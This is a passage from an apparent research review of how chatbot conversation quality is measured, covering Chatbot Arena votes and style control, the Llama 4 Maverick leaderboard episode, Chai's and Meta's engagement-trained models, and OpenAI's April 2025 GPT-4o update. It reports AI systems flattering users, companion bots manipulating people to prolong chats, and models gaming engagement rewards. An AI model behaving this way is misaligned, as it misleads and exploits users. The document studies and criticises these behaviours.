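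Another option is to ask the people who had the conversation. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, collected 776 ratings from people who had each spoken with one of seven voice assistants for ten minutes. Their complaints included robotic speech and excessive verbosity. Those assistants weren't Moshi, but the complaint about verbosity is a reason for caution about Moshi's engagement scores, because an annotator can skim a long reply that a user has to sit through.

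### Later work on Moshi's timing

Two members of the Moshi team returned to the problem a year later with different measures. In *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) trained Moshi with reinforcement learning on short clips from recorded human conversations. Moshi produced several continuations of each clip and was rewarded under a set of rules for staying quiet during pauses, answering promptly, making brief listening sounds such as "mm-hm" at the right moments, and responding when interrupted. A language model also scored transcripts of its replies, so that faster answers wouldn't come at the expense of content.

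The table compares the original Moshi with the version trained on the Seamless collection of face-to-face conversations, using a benchmark of prerecorded speech.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over during a user's pause | 52.8% | 46.3% |
| Takes over when a brief listening sound would do | 25.5% | 14.5% |
| Takes its turn when the user has finished | 73.9% | 95.8% |
| Delay in replying after an interruption | 1.38 s | 0.41 s |
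| GPT-4o's rating of that reply's relevance (0–5) | 3.44 | 3.63 |

These measures are more specific than a score for "flow", and they need to be read together. Ohashi and colleagues also trained versions of Moshi on telephone calls. The version trained without the examples of pauses answered after 0.05 seconds but took over during 74% of pauses. The version trained without the examples of turn-taking took over during only 29% of pauses but needed 0.30 seconds to answer. A developer who compared only the delays would have chosen the version that interrupted more. *FLEXI* (2025) similarly attributes much of the original Moshi's speed to starting before the user has finished.

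The trade-off persists with a newer training method. *HiPLEX* (2026) describes a method that made PersonaPlex, a model based on Moshi, better at waiting through pauses than the method of Ohashi and colleagues did. However, the model also took its turn less often when the user had finished and replied more slowly after an interruption.

Ohashi and colleagues also tested longer, live conversations, but another voice model played the user and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the results. For everyday conversations, the turn-taking score rose from 3.28 to 3.44 and the instruction-following score rose from 2.22 to 2.62. The researchers left human evaluation to future work, so the study doesn't show whether people enjoyed talking to Moshi more.

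## Public votes: Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

Unlike the annotators in the Moshi study, who scored other people's conversations, visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own questions. Their votes produce a ranking that developers often quote when they release a model. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it quoted a high rating that belonged to a different version, tuned for conversation. The released version ranked far lower. Voters clearly preferred the conversational version, but it's harder to say whether it conversed better, because its answers were also longer and more heavily formatted, with emoji throughout.

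### From votes to ratings

LMSYS, a research group, launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types any message and gets answers from two models, shown only as A and B. The visitor can then vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", or continue the conversation first. The site reveals the models' names after the vote.

To rank the models, the site fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes together and puts the resulting scores on the scale used in chess. If R is a model's rating, then

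P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

When A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, A's expected win rate is 1/1.56, or 64%. A 400-point lead gives ten-to-one odds, or a win rate of about 91%.

LMSYS (2023) explained in its blog post *Chatbot Arena* that it counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. A 100-point lead could therefore mean 54 wins, 20 ties and 26 losses in 100 votes. LMSYS originally updated the ratings after each vote, which gave recent votes more weight. It switched to fitting all the votes at once because most models, unlike chess players, stay the same from one match to the next.

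### The two versions of Maverick

Meta announced Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 in *The Llama 4 herd*. The announcement gave an "experimental chat version" of Maverick a rating of 1417, near the top of the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Developers could download only a different version. According to Interconnects' *Llama 4*, many people had already noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on the Arena than elsewhere.

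On 8 April, the leaderboard's operators responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They also released more than 2,000 of the entry's battles, updated their policies and promised to test the downloadable version. By 12 April, that version ranked 32nd (The Decoder, 2025).

In its defence, Meta said it experiments with many versions of its models. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions, and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". Still, a reader of the announcement could easily have assumed that the downloadable model would do about as well.

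The Decoder found that in the published battles, the experimental version consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji. A commenter on the blog thezvi also described answers that opened by praising the user. Surge AI, a company with a commercial interest in criticising public votes, cites a user who asked the time and got bulleted options, bold text and emoji instead of an answer. The model presumably had no access to the time, but it could have said so in one sentence.

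This is probably a comparison between two preference-tuned models, one tuned much harder for chat, so it isn't a clean test of preference tuning. Meta trained Maverick with light SFT, then reinforcement learning, then light DPO, but didn't explain in its announcement what it did differently for the experimental version. The released model wasn't weak at everything. It ranked 15th of 101 models on a capability index at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, though that list contained different models from the Arena's.

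Lambert describes a cleaner case from March 2024. Starling Beta's developers started from OpenChat, an existing chat model, and trained it only with a reward model and reinforcement learning. The resulting model rose ten places on the Arena. Its answers also became longer. Lambert thinks the extra length helped readers, but this is difficult to check from votes alone.

### Taking style out of the ratings

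One way to check is to estimate how much style affects votes and subtract it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced this method, called style control, in August 2024. They added four terms to the rating model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β is a model's strength, and each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature: length, headings, bold text or lists. Each γ is the effect of that feature on votes, which the regression estimates along with the strengths. The length term starts from

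(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so a difference of 20 tokens matters more between short answers. It comes to 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20.

Suppose A wins 64% of its battles with B, and A's answers are always three times as long as B's. A 64% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.58 inside σ, and the length difference is 0.5. If the regression coefficient for length is 0.6, length accounts for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the gap. The remaining 0.28 corresponds to a 57% win rate, so style control would cut A's lead from 100 points to about 48.

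The adjustments changed the ranking. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

In 2025, Arena extended the method to emoji and tone, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort each model's answers into five categories from very negative to very positive. After the adjustment, the experimental Maverick dropped in rank and Claude 3.7, which had a plainer style, rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the win rate that a 100-point rating lead would give. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

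These adjustments don't reveal a model's true quality. When voters prefer a long answer, the regression can't separate the effect of its length from the effect of its content. It also estimates one average effect for each feature, so a useful numbered list and a pointless one get the same adjustment. Lambert argues that style is part of what makes an answer valuable, and attributes the earlier Llama 3's high Arena scores to a more succinct and entertaining personality. A developer who wants to know which model people enjoy may reasonably prefer the unadjusted rating.

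The effect of flattery is harder to remove. Telling the sourdough baker "You clearly have a feel for this" might count as positive tone, in which case the adjustment would remove some of the benefit. But the adjustment has no term for agreeing with a user who is wrong, so any votes won that way still raise the model's strength.

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji) found that raters favoured answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) cites similar work by Hosking and colleagues, who found that assertive answers bias human feedback and that such feedback gives too little weight to factual errors. A confident mistake can have the same length and formatting as a correct answer, and a neutral tone, so someone has to check the facts to detect it.

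### Private tests and published scores

Maverick also drew attention to how developers choose which models to enter. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions on the Arena under code names and did not have to publish all the scores. They counted 27 versions from Meta shortly before Llama 4 and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

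The best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of one model, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. To test this on Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

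Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so there was no evidence of a real difference. That's correct, and the margins for the two different versions also overlapped. But a company that publishes only its higher score benefits from this kind of noise, so Arena's reply doesn't answer the complaint.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

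Part of this disagreement is about which gains to count. If the versions are equally good, the gain from choosing the top-scoring one is pure luck, and fresh votes will remove it, as Arena argues. If voters do prefer some versions, choosing the favourite gives a lasting advantage, which Arena considers a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. This is reasonable only if the model that wins votes is also the better model, and the experimental Maverick put that in doubt.

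Willison was disappointed with Arena's first reply for a similar reason. Arena had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, but companies still had an incentive to test dozens of versions and pick the one that scored best. Arena had also published a score for the experimental Maverick, which was not the version released.

Companies also receive data from these tests. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would have gained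 as much with human voters.

One of the disputes seems to be mostly about which models count as open. Arena said the paper put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard when the true figure was 40.9%. The paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models. The paper gives a separate figure of 29.7% for models with downloadable weights, and the two add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

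After the criticism, Arena announced that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. The new votes should remove most of the luck from the score, but a developer could still choose a version for its style, such as the one with the most emoji.

### Does a vote measure dialogue quality?

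The argument for Arena votes is that the voters know what they wanted to ask. Observers often misjudge what a user liked, and benchmark questions may have little to do with anyone's needs. Arena voters also don't know which company's model they are judging. Their votes agree fairly well with more careful judgements. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had graduate students re-judge a sample of battles and check the facts with a search engine. The students agreed with the original voters 73–83% of the time and with each other 79–90% of the time.

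Those figures come from battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two clearly weaker models, which should have been easy to judge. Voters still chose GPT-4 Turbo over Llama 2 13B only 81% of the time, while the two students chose it 87% and 89% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

Surge AI reports much lower agreement, disagreeing with 52% of 500 votes. Choosing at random between two options would produce about 50% disagreement. Unless ties explain much of the difference, Surge must have used an unusual sample or a very different standard, so its result isn't good evidence that Arena votes are worthless.

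A stronger objection is that most votes follow a single answer rather than a conversation. In the data that Chiang and colleagues released, exchanges averaged 1.3 turns. We can't tell from such votes whether a chatbot later contradicts itself, forgets what the user said or becomes tiresome. A user who likes a long, cheerful first answer may find that style irritating by the tenth message.

The voters aren't representative of chatbot users. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) later analyzed 1.26 million votes and found that the most active 1% of voters had cast 22% of them.

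They also found that voters became harder to please. Among pairs of models that didn't change between May 2023 and August 2024, 14 had many votes in both years, and the share of "both are bad" votes for those pairs rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. That share also rose when the same voter judged the same pair again more than a month later, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the increase. Yet the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat in 2024.

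This is reassuring about the ranking, but it makes it harder to tell whether chatbots have become good enough. The average model on the site gained 245 rating points over the period, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 19.4% to 20.6%. A developer who compared that share before and after preference tuning, several months apart, could mistake rising expectations for a worse model. Collecting votes on both versions at the same time, as Smith and colleagues did with their ratings, would avoid this.

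### Longer conversations and separate questions

Petrova and colleagues designed the HUMAINE study to address several of these objections. They work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, in 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, to compare 28 models. Participants chose their own topics and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. They had to complete at least three turns, and the median conversation had six.

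Each participant then chose a winner or a tie on five questions. Four covered task performance and reasoning; communication style; how smoothly the model adapted during the conversation; and trust, ethics and safety. The fifth asked for an overall winner.

The models' rankings differed by question, which a single vote would not have shown. Grok 3 came second for task performance but eighth for both communication style and adaptiveness, while Mistral's Magistral Medium came second for adaptiveness and seventh for task performance. Many models had similar scores, so a shift of a few places may mean little.

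Participants aged 18–34 called task performance a tie in 32% of comparisons but the overall result a tie in only 9.7%. In at least 22% of comparisons, they chose an overall winner despite seeing no difference in how well the models did the task. Communication style probably decided many of these, since it was tied in only 17–20% of comparisons. Participants across all ages declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, perhaps because few conversations gave them reason to think about it.

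Preferences also varied with age. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Some of this must be noise, because each group made only about 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons, an average of 130 to 190 per model. But the groups were similar in size, so noise alone wouldn't explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity or politics. A chatbot tuned on the votes of young enthusiasts could easily suit older users less well.

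HUMAINE also has weaknesses as a test of conversation. Participants were paid to talk to a chatbot, and 71.5% of the conversations involved looking for information. Sending every message to both models keeps the comparison fair but makes the exchange less natural, because a user's answer to one model's question also goes to the other model. The study also compared finished models from different companies, so it can't isolate the effect of preference tuning. The same method would work well for comparing an SFT model with its preference-tuned version.

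### Arena in 2026

*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Arena had collected more than 10 million votes and had annualized revenue of $100 million from evaluations it sells to AI labs and other companies. Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks, which makes independent access to the votes more important, though it doesn't prove that the rankings are biased. Arena's *FAQ* states that the company shares part of its data with researchers and that only votes cast while the models are anonymous affect the rankings. Developers can still test unreleased models under code names.

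Arena has also expanded from questions to tasks, and by November 2026 its home page invited visitors to have models build dashboards, browser games and online shops. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new entries in October on separate leaderboards for web development and for agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Visitors can play a game before judging it, so one that looks good but doesn't work should be less likely to win. However, these votes still express preferences, and they reveal little about whether either model is good to talk to.

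## Usage as a measure of engagement: the Chai experiments

Arena votes don't show whether people would keep talking to a chatbot or come back to it, but a company that runs a chat app can measure both directly. Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, published an early large test of this kind in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The 30-day test compared three ways of choosing the app's replies. All three improved on the original chatbot, but the one that produced the longest conversations did the least to bring users back.

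### What the app recorded

The researchers used four measures:

- Mean conversation length is the average number of messages a user sends in a conversation.
- Retry rate is the share of replies that the user asked the chatbot to regenerate at least once.
- Star rating is the share of rated replies that received at least a given number of stars, out of four. The app asked for a rating on 5% of replies.
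- Day-30 retention is the share of new users who are active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

On its blog, Chai Research calls retention its "north star metric". But measuring it takes a month, and a bad model could annoy users throughout. Chai therefore used conversation length as a proxy in A/B tests that usually lasted 12 hours. It normally tested retention only for versions that beat the previous best on length. This works only if length and retention rank the versions in roughly the same order.

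A few very long conversations can also greatly change the average conversation length. On one day in October 2022, half of the app's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The researchers therefore left out conversations of more than 100 messages, which means the average can fall when a conversation gets longer. For example, conversations of 10, 20 and 90 messages average 40, but if the longest grows to 150, it is excluded and the average falls to 15.

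### From behaviour to a reward model

Chai's chatbot was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters that the researchers had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary conversational data made it bland. They scored its replies with a separate reward model, trained on what users did next rather than on labels from paid annotators.

For the continuation label, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages. With K = 1, any further message was enough, but K = 2 worked better. For the retry label, a reply counted as good unless the user asked for another one. A third label required both conditions.

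These labels rely partly on guesses about users' motives. The continuation rule marks down the last replies of every conversation, including those that ended because the user's train arrived. The app also cut off non-paying users at 70 messages a day, and under the published rule the last replies before the cut-off count as unengaging even if the user would have continued. Some of this noise should average out over the millions of examples, and each tenfold increase in training examples did add about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length.

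The reward model estimates the probability that a reply will earn the label, given the conversation so far. Chai used it for best-of-N selection:

1. The chat model writes N different replies to the same message, usually four.
2. The reward model scores each one.
3. The user sees only the reply with the highest score.

The chat model's weights never change, and the app discards three out of every four replies the model writes. This method tests whether a reward model can learn from users which replies will keep them interested, which is the part of preference tuning that matters here. It isn't preference tuning in the strict sense, though, and the labels don't come from comparing two replies.

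Selection only helps if the model already writes some good replies. If 30% of its replies are good and the reward model always scores those highest, picking the best of four gives the user a good reply 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time.

### The 30-day comparison

Irvine and colleagues assigned new users to the original chatbot or to one of three versions with a reward model. The table gives the changes relative to the original.

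| Reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| User doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

These are relative changes, and the paper doesn't give the underlying retention rate. If 10 in every 100 new users of the original chatbot were active on day 30, an increase of 30.3% would raise that number to about 13.

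The continuation version had the longest conversations but the lowest retention. The no-retry version had the shortest conversations, but its retention was 12.6 points higher than the continuation version's, a large gap compared with the error margins. It's less clear that predicting both events improved retention over predicting retries alone, because that gap is 5.6 points and the paper doesn't specify whether its margins are one standard error or a 95% interval. Retry rates were similar across the three versions, and the version trained to avoid retries reduced them least.

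The paper's abstract says that conversation length rose by up to 70%, "which translates to" a retention gain of more than 30%. The 30-day results don't support that wording, since the version with the best retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. Under Chai's usual procedure, a version that lengthened conversations by 3.6% probably wouldn't have been tested for retention.

The two measures may disagree because a retry is a clearer complaint. The user is still there and wants a different reply, whereas conversations end for many reasons. Another possible explanation is that a version with better retention has different users left to measure. Suppose one version keeps ten keen users, who each send 30 messages per conversation, and a better version also keeps five casual users, who each send 12. The average falls from 30 to 24, although people are using the app more. The researchers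 averaged conversation length over the whole 30 days, so this could have lowered the figure for the no-retry version. Counting total messages per user originally assigned to each version, with zeros for those who left, would avoid the problem.

The short tests also gave much larger gains in length, 50.9% with a reward model that predicted continuation and 20.6% with one that predicted retries. These tests included existing users and apparently used a larger reward model. But in another test, a reward model about six times as large raised the gain only from 28% to 33%, so size probably doesn't explain most of the difference. A gain measured over half a day may not reliably predict the gain over a month.

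### Other reasons for the numbers to move

Irvine and colleagues found that response speed alone affected engagement. Adding a delay of one second cut conversation length by 3.0%, and two seconds cut it by 6.1%. A/B tests of preference tuning can therefore mislead if one version replies faster. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, reports that retraining its model on live user behaviour increased the share of edits that users kept by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. But the new version was also 10.3% faster, which may account for some of the improvement.

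Star ratings had little room to rise, because 84.3% of them were already the maximum. A reward model trained to predict four-star replies lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is within the 2.5-point margin of error. Training it to predict replies with at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by 8.7% and 9.8%, respectively. Avoiding bad replies seems to have helped more than looking for excellent ones.

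A long conversation can mean interest, confusion or an unfinished task. The sourdough baker who reads "Twelve hours is probably too long" might leave satisfied after one message, while one who is told to wait a few more hours might come back next week with another flat loaf and count as a retained user. Length is easier to defend as a measure for an entertainment app like Chai than for an assistant. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company tracks whether users return but doesn't judge success by time spent, because less time is often "a sign it worked".

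Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether the selected replies were more coherent or whether users benefited from them. Chai sells a premium service, and Chai Research's *Applied Research* page links better AI to "monetization and engagement", so the company had a commercial interest in retention. That interest doesn't undermine the random assignment, and the researchers published the table that complicates their headline result. However, the paper still contains "X%" in place of some results, including one error margin.

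### Keeping people without pleasing them

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tested part of the Chai design more critically in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They used 3.1 million replies from the public deployment of BlenderBot to train a classifier to predict whether the user would respond. For each message, the classifier then chose from 20 candidate replies. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's and saw no improvement. The chosen replies lost more often than they won, by one percentage point.

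The share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%, and that of unfriendly replies from 9% to 12.5%. These percentages seem to come from about 200 replies per version, so they are imprecise. Pang and colleagues suggest that the classifier favoured replies that provoked people into answering. With the same selection method but a classifier that predicted a joyful response of at least five words, wins exceeded losses by 9.5 points and controversial replies fell to 8.5%.

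In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) showed experimentally that a chatbot can prolong a conversation without making it more enjoyable. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The bot's reply to the goodbye depended on the participant's group.

| Bot's answer to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds |
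|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" and a plea to stay | 0.93 | 42 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 |

Participants' reports suggested that they sent the extra messages out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, 75.4% of participants repeated that they were leaving. In another of the paper's experiments, the tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app. Judged by mean conversation length, the tactics would look like improvements, though their harm might eventually show up in retention.

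The paper also includes an audit of companion apps, in which Chai's chatbots responded manipulatively to 13.5% of 200 scripted goodbyes. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz and zero for Flourish, a wellbeing app. The audit came well after Chai's experiments and can't show whether training on engagement caused the behaviour.

### Training the chat model on reactions

Later experiments at Meta did change the chat model's weights. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of Meta AI's replies would receive a heart emoji. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, though people who already liked the app may have been more likely to do both. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three were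 rewarded for helpfulness and safety, but predicted hearts carried no weight in one, moderate weight in another and strong weight in the third.

In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, moderate weight raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7% and strong weight by 28%. Only about one reply in 1,000 got a heart without either change, so the larger gain amounts to about 280 more hearts per million replies. The 95% interval for the smaller gain ran from about 1% to 19%, and was probably too narrow because it was calculated as if prompts from the same user were independent.

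The models received more hearts, but their helpfulness score fell by 4% with moderate weight on hearts and 16% with strong weight. Users often give a heart to a chatbot's closing message, so the models learned to say goodbye. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with moderate weight and 2.8% with strong weight, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. With strong weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished. Rewarding continuation can have the opposite effect and make a chatbot provoke people into staying.

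*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest live evidence, from Meta's AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team released eight new versions between August 2024 and April 2025 and ran a seven-day A/B test of each. They measured engagement breadth, the average share of days on which users engaged, and engagement depth, the average amount of engagement among users who engaged. Seven of the eight versions raised both. The largest gains were 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

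Each version went through SFT, a small amount of DPO and reinforcement learning. Most of the reward came from annotators' judgements of which reply was more engaging. The researchers also trained models to predict users' behaviour, including whether they would continue within ten minutes, but found the predictions unsuitable as direct rewards. For example, users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where flattery is common, and rarely gave one to useful clarifying questions. The team used predictions of continuation and thumbs-up only to help choose sampled replies for the SFT data, so their selection, unlike Chai's, changed the chat model itself.

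Version 12 was the one failure. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, the highest figure for any release. With real users, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, had scored the new version higher only 43.7% of the time, which could have been a warning. Nie and colleagues now try to keep such win rates below 65%, although one failure is weak evidence for an exact limit.

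These experiments come closer than Chai's to showing that preference-based training increases engagement, but they don't isolate its effect, because successive versions also differed in their data and features. Adding image generation, for example, raised breadth by 1.7% in one test. In the cleanest comparison, two models were trained with reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint. The one trained on prompts from the latest model's conversations had 10.6% more depth than the one trained on prompts from older versions. None of the reported tests compares an SFT model with its preference-tuned successor. The paper also doesn't specify whether depth counts messages, minutes or something else. Meta has much the same commercial interest in engagement as Chai.

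### Learning from what users write next

A developer can also look at what the user's next message says, which may help to separate interest from confusion. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on 14,000 real conversations this way. Their method calculates how likely the model is to write each token of a reply, both with and without a preview of the user's next message:

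signal for token i = log[ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ]

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the reply and o is the user's next message. Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. For example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains. The model is less likely to write the extra words when its input includes the complaint, so training makes them less likely. If the user had instead moved on to an arithmetic question, the signal would have been close to zero. Under the continuation label, both messages would have counted equally in the reply's favor.

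Qwen3 8B improved modestly on AlpacaEval, from 49.3 to 51.9 when the researchers used conversations selected for containing feedback and to 50.7 with a random sample. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found feedback in more than half of users' later messages but reports mixed results from training on it. Behaviour during reading may also help. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64% by adding mouse movements and webcam estimates of gaze, though with only 59 paid workers. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested their models on benchmarks and simulated users, so a live trial is still needed to establish whether people prefer talking to them.

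## When users' approval misled: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can release a worse version of a chatbot because users preferred it in a live trial. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update to everyone but began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it had relied partly on similar signs of approval both to train the model and to justify releasing it.

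*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to "excessively agree with, flatter, or validate users". Giving up a correct answer under pressure is one form of it, but a reply can be sycophantic without endorsing anything the user said. In the paper's example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user but tells them what they probably hoped to hear.

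### A new reward signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failed release in unusual detail. The roll-out finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that the model's behaviour was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about a day. Besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

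OpenAI trains its chat models with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, which scores each reply using several reward signals. The April update changed how the company used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

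A simple version of the arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose that

total reward = primary signal + w × thumbs signal

and that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With w at 0.4, the honest reply wins by 1.00 to 0.96. With w at 0.6, the flattering reply wins by 1.14 to 1.10. The primary signal still favours honesty by the same margin, but training now pushes the model towards flattery. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

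In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from single replies, not pairs, and that this model proved too easy to over-optimise. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy results when the person who writes a prompt also judges the reply. Unlike most of the rankings behind InstructGPT, a thumbs-up comes from the person being flattered, who can give it before trying the advice.

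### Four checks before release

OpenAI describes four kinds of check that a new version goes through.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
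| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | No separate result published |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

A model normally goes through safety checks before A/B tests, so the update presumably passed those checks. OpenAI launched it based on users' reactions and later called the decision "the wrong call".

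For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate updates, and one, later called HH, did best in the A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. If so, a better behavioural measure than thumbs ratings might not have prevented OpenAI's mistake, because users also returned more often to the sycophantic version.

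Neither account gives the size of any of these effects, the number of users or the length of the test. OpenAI's early assessment is that several changes may have combined, whereas Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's teams found a single cause, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. Readers can't check either explanation because OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of versions trained with and without the thumbs signal.

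The two accounts also differ on what the expert testers found. OpenAI said that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong the conversation, and three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Which account is right determines whether OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy or overruled testers who had already identified it.

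### Why good results were weak evidence

As in the PersoDPO study, OpenAI tested its model on much the same measure it had used in training. The weakness was milder here because the A/B tests collected fresh reactions from real people, so they fairly tested whether users liked the model. But OpenAI had trained the model to be liked, and a good result couldn't show whether users liked it for better answers or for flattery.

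A separate test for sycophancy could have distinguished the two. OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour included avoiding sycophancy, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

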